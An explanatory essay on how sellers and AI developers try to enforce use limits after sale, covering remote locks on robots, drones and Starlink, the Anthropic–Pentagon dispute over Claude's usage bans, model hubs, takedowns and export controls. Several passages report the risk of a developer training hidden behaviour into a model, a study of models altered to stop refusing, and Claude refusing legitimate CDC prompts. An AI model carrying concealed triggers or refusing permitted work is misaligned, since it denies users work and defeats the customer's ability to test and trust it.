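An expiring license, like the one in the delivery robot example, avoids this problem. Michael Perry of Boston Dynamics said the company could decline to renew the license of a buyer who broke its terms, which would eventually deactivate the robot (FAD Magazine, 2020). The buyer could keep using the robot until the license ran out.

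Many machines also rely on online functions that the seller can withdraw. Boston Dynamics sells Orbit, its software for managing groups of robots, by subscription. Its *Orbit Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2024) covers a cloud version that the company can update to fix serious security flaws. Losing Orbit would inconvenience a factory with twenty Spot robots much more than a vandal with one. Sellers sometimes give up this leverage to satisfy customers who want privacy. For example, DJI's *End-User License Agreement* covers software that lets companies run the drone maker's 4G service on private servers.

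Of these machines, a satellite internet terminal depends most on its seller, because it has little use without the satellites. The table shows what an owner typically keeps after disconnecting each type of machine, though models and contracts vary.

| Machine | Keeps working | Stops or becomes outdated |
|---|---|---|
| Spot | Walking and control by tablet, while the license is valid | Cloud fleet management and updates |
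| Unitree robot dog | Walking under a handheld remote | Updates and online speech recognition |
| DJI drone | Flight, camera and any limits already stored on board | New maps and firmware |
| Deere harvester | Field work, unless a lock command has already arrived | Remote tracking and diagnostics |
| Starlink terminal | A local network at most | Internet access |

### Spot and the paintball gun

The art group MSCHF mounted a paintball gun on Spot, a Boston Dynamics robot, and planned to let strangers steer the robot and fire the gun through a website. It gave Boston Dynamics several days to react before putting the robot to use in February 2021. The company publicly condemned the project and, according to MSCHF, offered two more robots for free if the group removed the gun. MSCHF also told its audience that every Spot had a "backdoor override" and that if the robot stopped working, they would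 know why.

The performance went ahead on February 24, so Boston Dynamics either lacked a quick way to stop that robot or chose not to use it in time. The company may have had good reasons to hold back, since a paintball gun in a gallery put nobody in serious danger and a shutdown would have alarmed its industrial customers. Its current terms make clear that the first buyer agrees to such a shutdown.

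### DJI's flight limits and sales halt

DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, long used geofencing to keep its products away from airports and other sensitive places. The drone compared its satellite position with a stored map and would not take off in or fly into restricted zones. Pilots with permission could ask DJI to unlock some of these zones.

In March 2022, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked DJI to block drones that Russian forces were using in the invasion. DJI replied that it could set up a geofence over Ukraine if the government formally requested one, but that it would apply to every DJI drone there. A geofence restricts drones by location, regardless of who is flying them, so it would also have hurt Ukrainian soldiers, who depended on DJI drones too.

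DJI suspended business in Russia and Ukraine on April 26, 2022. Soldiers on both sides continued to fly its drones, which volunteers and traders bought elsewhere and brought in. Russian programmers also distributed modified firmware that removed some of DJI's limits. The suspension probably raised prices and made supply less reliable, but drones bought in third countries worked as well as those sold by authorized dealers.

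DJI later voluntarily gave up much of its control in the United States. On January 13, 2025, it announced that its US flight apps would replace most blocks with warnings pilots could dismiss, as it had done in several European countries a year earlier. DJI argued that operators should bear final responsibility and pointed out that US regulators did not require geofencing. The announcement came four days after a drone damaged a firefighting plane near Los Angeles.

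The old blocks could not stop a determined attacker with modified firmware. They were more useful against careless pilots who did not know they were near an airport or a fire. A warning may still stop many of those pilots, but only if they read it and turn back.

### Deere's harvesters in Chechnya

Russian troops took 27 pieces of farm machinery, worth nearly $5 million, from a Deere dealership in occupied Melitopol, CNN reported on May 1, 2022. Satellite tracking showed that some of it had traveled more than 700 miles to Chechnya. The thieves could not start the harvesters, which had been locked remotely.

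CNN's source, an unnamed contact with knowledge of the theft, said the thieves were looking for experts to bypass the lock. It is not clear whether they succeeded. Even if they failed, they could sell the harvesters for parts, so the lock only reduced the value of the theft.

A harvester can cut wheat without Deere's servers. The lock worked because the command apparently reached the machines before the thieves disconnected them, and because the thieves lacked the tools or knowledge to unlock them. If they had removed the communications equipment before driving away, the harvesters might have kept working. American farmers' use of cracked dealer software shows that such a lock may stop an unprepared thief but not someone with time to find the right program.

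### Starlink's list of approved terminals

Starlink, the satellite internet service run by SpaceX, became essential to Ukrainian troops soon after the invasion. Russian troops used it too, with terminals they obtained unofficially, and by January 2026 Ukraine was finding terminals on Russian attack drones. SpaceX first limited service to terminals moving at high speed. In early February, SpaceX and Ukraine's defense ministry, which Fedorov now led, switched to a list of approved terminals. Ukrainian civilians, companies and soldiers had to register theirs, and any unlisted terminal in the country lost service.

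Russian units lost connections along the front within days, according to Ukrainian officials and Russian military bloggers. Analysts at the Institute for the Study of War thought Ukraine probably took advantage of the disruption in counterattacks later that month. Russian forces had other radio links and satellites, but none matched Starlink's speed and portability.

Registration solved the problem with the proposed geofence for drones, which would have blocked everyone in an area. SpaceX could instead block everyone except the users Ukraine vouched for. The restriction then depended on the accuracy of the list, and Ukrainian officials warned that Russians were paying or pressuring Ukrainians, including the families of prisoners of war, to register terminals on their behalf.

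### Where control held

SpaceX could enforce its Starlink restriction against an army because each terminal needed a service that only SpaceX supplied, and Russia had no equal substitute. DJI had little power over drones that could fly without it. Halting sales could not affect drones already in use, and other buyers could resell new ones. Unitree sells its Go2 robot for about $1,600, so an army that feared a remote shutdown could keep spares or study one to learn how to remove the connection.

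How hard it is for users to switch suppliers matters as much as the technical design. If Boston Dynamics disabled every armed Spot, it would keep Spot out of the fighting, which may be what the company wants, but an army could still buy robot dogs from Ghost Robotics or Unitree. SpaceX's advantage could also shrink as competing satellite networks grow.

Deere's lock held, at least for a while, without a continuing service. If a lock command arrives before the owner or thief disconnects the machine, the lock can last as long as the firmware that enforces it. Remote locks are therefore useful against theft, where the dealer soon notices a missing machine. They are less useful against an owner who plans a forbidden use, because the owner can disconnect the machine before giving the maker any reason to act.

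### Mistakes and hijacking

The Starlink list also cut off some Ukrainian soldiers. Many of them used unregistered terminals that volunteers had bought abroad, so they lost service along with the Russians. The ministry could add these terminals to the list, but losing a connection at the front can lead to deaths before anyone restores it.

If misuse is rare, automatic detection would produce many more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose 20,000 robots are in use and ten carry weapons. A detector that recognizes 90% of the armed robots and wrongly flags only 0.5% of the others would flag nine armed robots and about 100 harmless ones. A company that immediately disabled every flagged robot would mostly stop legitimate work. Asking a person to review each alarm would help, provided the owner could appeal quickly and the robot could stop safely in the meantime, since cutting power to a Spot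 on a staircase could injure someone below it.

Anyone who steals control of the remote channel gains the same powers as the maker. In 2025, hackers obtained the management keys for a third-party cloud service that Unitree's Go1 robots used, according to iTiger's *Unitree Technology Responds to Robot Security Vulnerabilities*. The service provided a tunnel, a connection for reaching a robot remotely. Attackers could use the stolen keys from a distance, whereas the Bluetooth flaw found in other Unitree models that year required them to be nearby. A maker can reduce this danger by having each robot check the signature on a command and by requiring several employees to approve a shutdown, but a tunnel that owners don't know about is hard to defend.

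### Buyers who fear the switch

When a seller remotely disables one customer's machine, other customers learn that it could disable theirs. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Elon Musk had ordered a Starlink shutdown over parts of Ukraine in September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, and that troops lost communications. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. European governments have looked for alternatives to Starlink, partly because they don't want one foreign company to decide whether their armies can communicate.

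Chinese robots raise similar fears in the United States. American lawmakers warned in May 2025 that Unitree robots in state prisons could expose data and allow remote surveillance, according to Kharon. In July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) stopped approving new models of foreign-made advanced robots. The FCC cited security risks, and Beijing accused it of protectionism, according to AP's *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026). Ma's *China’s Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions* (2026) reports that Unitree said its existing major products could stay on sale.

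This distrust can undermine the restriction. An army that expects to break a maker's rules has the strongest reason to choose a machine that works without a connection to the maker, while hospitals and factories may accept a connection in return for support. Over time, the machines that the maker can still switch off may belong mainly to customers who would have followed its rules anyway.

### Legal limits on disabling what someone has bought

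Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a set of commercial rules that US states have adopted, a lender may disable equipment after the borrower defaults if it can do so without a breach of the peace. A seller that has been paid in full has no such general right and has to rely on the contract. Shutting down a machine without the owner's consent could be unlawful interference with property or even a violation of federal anti-hacking law.

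Boston Dynamics has the first buyer's consent through its terms of sale, but a second owner may never have agreed to them. Even if the second owner has no license to run the software, the company would not necessarily have the right to remotely disable their machine.

Consumer protection law can limit shutdowns even when the terms seem to allow them. In 2016 Nest ended the online service for Revolv, a $300 home-automation hub, which made the devices useless. The Federal Trade Commission investigated whether this was an unfair practice. It closed the case without action, partly because few people owned the hub and Nest offered refunds, but it warned that customers would not reasonably expect a company to disable a device they had bought.

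In October 2022, Germany's highest civil court ruled against a French carmaker's financing company that rented out batteries for electric cars. The company's standard terms let it block charging remotely after it ended the rental. The court held this clause invalid for consumers because blocking the battery also made the customer's own car useless, and because it forced the customer to sue when the company should have had to. A robot maker that leases out a battery or a software license for a robot the customer owns could face the same objection. Courts may give business customers less protection, and the case for an immediate shutdown is much stronger when a robot threatens someone's life than when its owner is behind on payments.

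### Liability that grows with control

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It covers software as well as physical goods. Manufacturers are liable for injuries and certain other harm that their defective products cause, even if no one proves they were negligent.

A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that a defect probably did not exist when it released the product. The directive removes this defense when the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. The ability to supply updates counts as control. A robot maker that stays connected to its machines can therefore face claims over flaws that appear years after the sale.

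If an attacker hijacked a robot through a flaw its maker could have patched, an injured bystander could claim against the maker, and the attacker's part in the injury would not reduce the maker's liability. A bystander shot by a rifle the owner had bolted to the robot would have a harder case, because the robot might not be defective. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control, and then puts it on the market or into service, can also take on the manufacturer's liability for it.

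Courts have not decided whether failing to switch off a dangerous machine could itself make the product defective. A victim could argue that people are entitled to expect a maker who knows a robot is armed to use its shutdown function. The argument seems strongest if the maker advertised the function as a safety feature and ignored a specific warning. It is weak if the maker didn't know the robot was armed, which gives makers a reason not to monitor their customers closely.

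A maker could limit its exposure by giving up its connection to the product after the sale, but then it couldn't fix security flaws remotely. Makers will have less freedom to do this in the EU from December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act will require those selling most connected products to handle vulnerabilities and provide security updates throughout a stated support period.

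## Use restrictions on a military customer: the Anthropic and Pentagon dispute

A developer may know who its customer is and have a signed agreement, yet be unable to check whether the customer complies. Anthropic was in this position with the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. The Pentagon ran Claude on classified networks under a usage policy, and in early 2026 the two sides came into dispute over two of the policy's limits.

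### How Claude reached classified networks

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Anthropic was the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified work, and the defense technology company Palantir hosted Claude inside secure military networks. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told the magazine that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an independent agent. It summarized intelligence and was not connected to weapons.

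From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers that will handle classified material the commercial version may refuse. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how a version gets into use:

1. Anthropic trains the model and hands it to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors.
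2. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test it with prompts that resemble real tasks.
3. The Pentagon approves it, and from then on the model does not change.
4. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which goes through the same tests before it replaces the old one.

Commercial Claude also has software that monitors for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, a reduced version gives each prompt a risk score, but it can't block anything and Anthropic can't read the scores. Anthropic therefore had to rely on its usage policy and the model's training.

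The policy for military work was looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, but it always forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The companies that ran the platforms agreed to this policy, so Anthropic might have had to bring any claim for breach of contract against one of them rather than the Pentagon.

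### "All lawful uses"

In the fall of 2025, during talks about putting Claude on another Pentagon platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required similar wording in all of the department's AI contracts. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two bans.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each ban. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill soldiers or civilians. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written for what AI can do with large amounts of information about Americans. If he is right, some of the surveillance Anthropic wanted to prevent is legal, so a promise to obey the law would not prevent it.

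Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept his terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

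Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, wrote in a memo that Anthropic was seeking an "operational veto". He later said that Anthropic's leaders had stated at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to cross one of the two lines. Anthropic denies that it ever wanted a role in approving operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a military can't plan with confidence if the supplier of an essential AI system reserves control over lawful uses.

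This objection is strong against granting exceptions by phone, because a commander may not have time to wait for an answer, and voters can replace a president but not the head of a private company. It is weaker against the bans themselves, since the Pentagon could use another supplier's model for the forbidden work, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

### What Anthropic could see and stop

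In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed on April 22, Anthropic maintains that it could not have vetoed anything. According to the brief, once Claude is running on a classified network, Anthropic has no access to it, cannot see how the military uses it, and has no technical means to change it or turn it off. The company says it can influence the model's behavior only before deployment.

At first, the government feared that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during a military operation, as Michael warned in March. He did not repeat that claim in his next sworn statement, a week later. Government lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern", and worried instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version before delivering it. At a hearing in May, the government's lawyer suggested that the software could contain "red line" restrictions "that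 the government isn't aware of", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports.

This second fear has a technical basis, because a developer could train a model to behave differently in rare situations and the customer might not catch it in testing. But this applies to any supplier's model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other AI models. Anthropic added that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms.

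Claude's trained refusals caused trouble for one government customer in 2025, when the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem. The agency noticed the refusals in ordinary use, but Anthropic would have had no comparable way to notice a military user breaking the surveillance ban.

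Amodei's comments on a strike in Iran illustrate how little Anthropic could see of the military's use of Claude. The strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab during the war that began on February 28, 2026. The US military's Maven targeting system reportedly ran Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. He had an obvious interest in distancing his company from the deaths, so his statement alone is weak evidence. But it fits the account of Claude Gov that the government did not dispute in court. Even if Claude had helped to select the target, a strike that a person approved might not have broken either ban.

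The Pentagon could make such limits easier to check without showing Anthropic classified prompts. For example, a contract could let an independent auditor with a security clearance read the risk scores and investigate the highest ones. The Pentagon would have to agree to this, and the auditor would see only what the software had flagged.

### Two statutes and two courts

On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that he was having the company designated a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. He also required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

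On March 4, Anthropic received formal notices under two laws. The same day, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote that they were "very close". Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9, because challenges under the two laws go to different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| What the Pentagon may do | Exclude a supplier from its national security systems | Exclude a supplier from its purchases of software and other information technology |
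| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Early decision | Blocked the designation on March 26 | Refused to pause the designation on April 8 |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, September 25 |

Judge Rita Lin's March injunction in San Francisco also blocked Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors, but it left the Pentagon free to choose another AI supplier by lawful means.

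The D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) of April 8 gave more weight to the war. The judges expected Anthropic to suffer some irreparable harm but considered it mainly financial. They were unwilling to make the military prolong its dealings with "an unwanted vendor" during a conflict. Axios' *Anthropic* explains that the two early decisions together barred Anthropic from new Pentagon contracts but let it keep working with other agencies.

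The D.C. Circuit heard arguments on May 19. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao suggested that AI's unpredictability and the Pentagon's distrust of Anthropic might be enough to justify the designation. Judge Karen Henderson called it "a spectacular overreach" and saw no evidence of malice.

Lin issued her final ruling first, on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that section 3252 targets covert sabotage, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by insisting on contract terms. The record contained no evidence that the Pentagon had considered any less drastic measure.

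On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating continued use of Claude as a national security risk. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Katsas reasoned that weighing the risks of new technology was Hegseth's responsibility. Henderson dissented.

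The statutes' wording may explain part of the disagreement. Section 3252 concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, while section 4713 also covers a risk that someone will "otherwise manipulate" it. The D.C. Circuit majority was also more willing to defer to the Pentagon's judgment, whereas Lin wanted a concrete reason to expect sabotage.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed several panel rulings that favored the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The request was still pending in November.

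Neither lawsuit can restore the two bans, because Anthropic accepts that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers and negotiate its own terms. Even a complete victory would remove only the label and its penalties.

### The leverage that remained

Anthropic could still refuse to renew its agreement on the Pentagon's terms, and it did. The wording of the bans evidently mattered to the Pentagon, even though the Pentagon could probably have broken them without Anthropic finding out. One likely reason is that military lawyers and contractors read contracts and generally try to follow them. A ban that the developer cannot police may still restrain such an organization, but it would do little to stop officials determined to ignore it.

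Withholding new versions puts more pressure on a customer as its old model falls behind. In April 2026, a month after the designation, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it. But withholding a new model does not disable the old one. The government can also resist. Hegseth raised the Defense Production Act, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during the phase-out.

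The Pentagon's dependence on Claude gave Anthropic some further leverage, but only for a while. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that replacing one model with another is simple. Getting a replacement through security reviews takes longer, as does retraining staff who have learned which of Claude's answers to double-check.

Anthropic could also train future models to refuse more military requests, though a model can't reliably distinguish a forbidden purpose from a permitted one. If Anthropic disclosed the refusals, the Pentagon could test for them and reject the model, but hiding them would mean doing what the government accused Anthropic of planning.

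Publicity was Anthropic's most expensive form of leverage. Lin concluded that the company's public statements, more than its position in private negotiations, had led to the punishment. The Pentagon canceled an agreement worth up to $200 million. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it, and one partner switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that all the measures together would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. Lin's injunction blocked the broadest of them, so the actual loss is probably smaller.

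The dispute also brought Anthropic some business. The D.C. Circuit cited a message in which Amodei told employees that the public saw the company as "the heroes" and that its app had reached second in the App Store. Such publicity would do little for a smaller supplier that depends on defense contracts. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology industry group, warns that the September ruling leaves contractors less certain about what could make them a supply chain risk.

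The Pentagon had other suppliers, and Hegseth told Amodei that they had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. According to Scientific American, it first accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility, then hastily added limits on surveillance after a backlash from its staff and the public. In a message to employees, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". He was criticizing a competitor that had just won the work his company lost, but OpenAI would face the same difficulty as Anthropic if it could not see how the military used its models.

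## What hosts, cloud providers and governments can add

A developer that can't stop a forbidden use itself can sometimes ask another company to stop it. Most people get open-weight models from a hub such as Hugging Face, many run them on rented servers, and anyone who sells a product built on them needs a way to take payments. The companies that provide these services can cut off a user without going to court. Governments can order these companies to act, and can punish people who never saw the developer's license.

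### Taking down a model

Hugging Face lets publishers gate a model, so that users must log in, share their contact details and accept the terms before they can download it. The publisher can approve requests automatically or one at a time. This gives the developer a name and evidence of agreement, both of which it would need in a contract case. But a user can give a false name, and the gate doesn't control copies made after download.

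Meta had this problem with LLaMA, its first Llama model. In February 2023, it offered the weights to approved researchers under a noncommercial license. About a week later, someone posted a torrent of them on the forum 4chan. A torrent lets people download a file from one another's computers, so no single host can remove it. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that Meta did not deny the leak and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers.

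Meta then sent takedown notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The act protects a website from liability for its users' infringement if, among other things, the website promptly removes material after a valid notice. The sender needs only a good-faith belief that the material infringes, so a notice can get material removed quickly even when the copyright is doubtful.

In Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), sent to GitHub on March 20, an agent for the company asserted that Meta owned the copyright or exclusive rights in LLaMA. The notice named one repository, llama-dl, which contained a script for downloading the weights. It alleged that most copies of the repository were also infringing, so GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network.

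The weights remained easy to find. CyberScoop reported that several torrents offered them. In a June 2023 letter (U.S. Senate, 2023), Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley complained that anyone in the world could get the full model, and asked Meta for copies of its takedown notices. One unofficial copy, *llama-7b*, stayed on Hugging Face. In February 2025 its page carried a notice to use the files only if Meta had granted access, and still showed 193,615 downloads in the previous month, though some were probably automated. By then Meta had released better models to the public, so it had little reason to pursue an old one.

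Takedown notices are even less useful against a forbidden use, because they cover only copyright infringement. GitHub warns that anyone who knowingly misrepresents material as infringing can be sued for damages. If a user sends a counter-notice, the site normally restores the material unless the copyright owner sues within about two weeks. A developer that sued would have to prove its doubtful copyright in the weights.

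### Hubs' own rules

A model hub can remove a model that breaks no license. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned an open model on millions of posts from a 4chan board known for hateful content. He released the result, GPT-4chan, under the Apache 2.0 license, and Hugging Face later removed it.

Hubs seem to tolerate most models altered to stop refusing requests. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) studied 8,608 repositories of such models. The 20 models it tested complied, on average, with 80.0% of unsafe requests, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. The 20 most popular publishers accounted for nearly 86% of downloads, so a hub could make these models much harder to find by closing a few accounts. But the publishers could move elsewhere, and security testers have legitimate uses for a model that doesn't refuse.

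In May 2025 Civitai, a hub for image models, banned models of real people under pressure from its payment companies. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found nearly 35,000 downloadable model variants designed to imitate particular people, most of them on Civitai. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times. Two months after the ban, 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face. The ban made the models less convenient to get, but it couldn't remove copies that people had already saved.

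App stores can cut off access for ordinary customers who would never install a model themselves, but they have to look for violations. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 102 apps in Apple's and Google's stores that could digitally undress people in photographs. Apple removed 28 of them after the group and reporters contacted it.

Cloud companies have the most power over very large models, which few people can run at home. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that policymakers should pay more attention to firms that provide access to models. Such a firm can easily refuse to offer Kimi K3 as a service. A cloud company has more difficulty policing a customer who rents an empty server and installs the weights privately, unless it inspects the customer's files.

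### California's duty to revoke a license

The California AI Transparency Act requires some developers to enforce one of their own license terms. It covers developers of generative AI systems that are publicly accessible in California and have more than a million monthly visitors or users. These developers must include a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems produce. The disclosure must identify the developer, the system and the time of creation, to the extent technically feasible.

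A developer that licenses such a system must require the licensee by contract to preserve the system's ability to add the disclosure. If the developer learns that a licensee has removed this ability, it must revoke the license within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system. The state attorney general, a city attorney or a county counsel can seek $5,000 per violation from the developer, and each day counts as a separate violation. They can also ask a court to stop a licensee that keeps using the system.

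The act therefore gives a developer a reason to take action even against a valuable customer, but it doesn't require the developer to search for breaches. A downloaded model also keeps working after the developer revokes the license, and in many image programs the mark is added by separate code that a user can delete.

A 2025 amendment, AB 853, postponed the start date from January 1 to August 2, 2026. From January 1, 2027, it also bars hubs that offer model weights or source code for download from knowingly providing a generative AI system that doesn't add the required disclosures. This ban may matter more than the duty to revoke, because a hub can remove an altered model before thousands of people download it.

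### Use restrictions and the EU's open-source exemption

The AI Act's exemption for open-source models also frees developers from preparing technical documentation for regulators. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use. The license must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model. Exempt developers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

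The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines disqualify a license if it allows only noncommercial or research use, sets limits based on the number of users, or requires a separate commercial license for particular uses. The guidelines do allow narrow, proportionate safety terms that address significant risks to public safety, security or fundamental rights.

A developer with an acceptable-use policy therefore doesn't automatically lose the exemption. A short clause banning biological weapons would probably be acceptable. Llama 4's terms wouldn't qualify even without their list of forbidden uses, because they set a 700-million-user threshold and exclude European companies from its multimodal models. Kimi K3's revenue threshold would also disqualify it. BigCode's license is less clear, because a regulator might accept its ban on malware but consider some of its other restrictions too broad.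 The guidelines don't bind the courts, so a cautious developer would keep its list of forbidden uses short.

### Bans that bind strangers

A statute also binds people who never accepted a license. Since December 2, 2026, the AI Act has banned "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nude images, as well as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. The prohibitions apply wherever the company got its model, and open-source systems are not exempt.

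San Francisco used older laws against the same kind of business. In August 2024 its city attorney, David Chiu, filed *People v. Sol Ecom* against the operators of 16 nudification websites, which had received more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year. California's unfair competition law lets a city attorney sue a business for breaking other laws, in this case laws on deepfake pornography and child abuse images, and sets a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. Chiu didn't need to show that the operators had agreed to any terms or that a developer had lost money.

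By June 2025 one defendant, Briver, had agreed to pay $100,000 and accept a permanent injunction, and ten of the sites were offline or no longer accessible in California. No developer appears to have done as well with a license against misuse of downloaded weights. But some defendants were based abroad, and an operator can reopen a site under another name. California therefore passed a law in 2025 that also targets the sites' suppliers. A company can face penalties if it keeps providing an essential service to such a site for more than 30 days after receiving evidence of what the site does.

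Laws don't ban everything developers want to forbid. Legislators have to agree that a use is harmful, and they often exempt the government. The AI Act, for example, doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it can't replace Meta's ban on military use.

### What export controls can reach

Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, US export rules generally stop applying to software and technology that someone has made public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting a file on an open website is enough. The rule has exceptions for some encryption software and for files that a machine can use directly to produce a gun, so the Commerce Department could try to add one for certain weights. That exception would stop new uploads by people who obey US law, but existing copies would keep circulating.

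The wording also creates a risk for developers that restrict distribution. Commerce could argue that weights released on terms like Llama 4's, which exclude some European users, were never "published" in this sense. Nobody appears to have tested this argument.

Sending unpublished weights to a foreign company is different because it is probably a release of technology, which export rules can cover, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have required licenses to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but exempted open-weight models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the framework.

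It is less clear whether using a hosted model counts as an export, as Commerce assumed when it restricted access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions from between 2009 and 2014 that treated remote access to software as outside the rules. A bill pending in Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests Commerce may not already have it. The Harvard analysis adds that a user who sends a prompt receives an answer and never sees the weights. A customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order.

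| Transaction | Can US export controls reach it? |
|---|---|
| Selling advanced chips abroad | Yes, though smuggling is a problem that location checks might reduce |
| Privately sending unpublished weights abroad | Probably |
| Letting foreigners use a hosted model | Disputed |
| Downloading weights already published without restrictions | Generally no |
| A Chinese developer publishing its own weights | Generally no, but chip controls can make the model harder to train |

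Khawam argues that export controls applied at the right chokepoints can still reduce the risks of open-weight models. Chips are the clearest example, because a government can stop a shipment of hardware but not the copying of a file. Just Security warns that controls on the models themselves would require developers to check who their users are, which would end open access. Such controls would also do little about misuse inside the United States.

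### The 2026 fight over open weights

The debate intensified in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, a senior White House official, accused Moonshot of training the model on the outputs of Anthropic's models, a technique called distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the White House could sanction Chinese developers. The year before, the Commerce Department had considered adding several of them to its Entity List.

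The Entity List mainly restricts what Americans may send to a listed company, so it may not stop them from downloading a file the company has published. Treasury sanctions could block payments to Moonshot, including the fees it wants from American cloud companies. But the main sanctions law protects "informational materials", according to the Harvard analysis, and the plaintiffs in a lawsuit over the June order already argue that this protection covers AI models.

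On July 24, NVIDIA and Microsoft led a coalition that urged policymakers to promote open-weight models, according to Fortune (2026). The coalition's letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), concedes that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. Its best argument is that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparable models they can study and adapt. It also warns that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure.

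Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only leading US developer to decline. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a statement on the company's behalf that it had never advocated a ban. He argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would miss the criminals and foreign armies he worries about, who are unlikely to operate as legitimate US businesses. He instead proposed tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

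Amodei's strongest reason for testing models before release is that nobody can withdraw the weights afterwards. He doubts the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that a capable model could help someone weaponize a virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defense would take years even in the best case. He accepts that testing would have to be global, including in China, to work.

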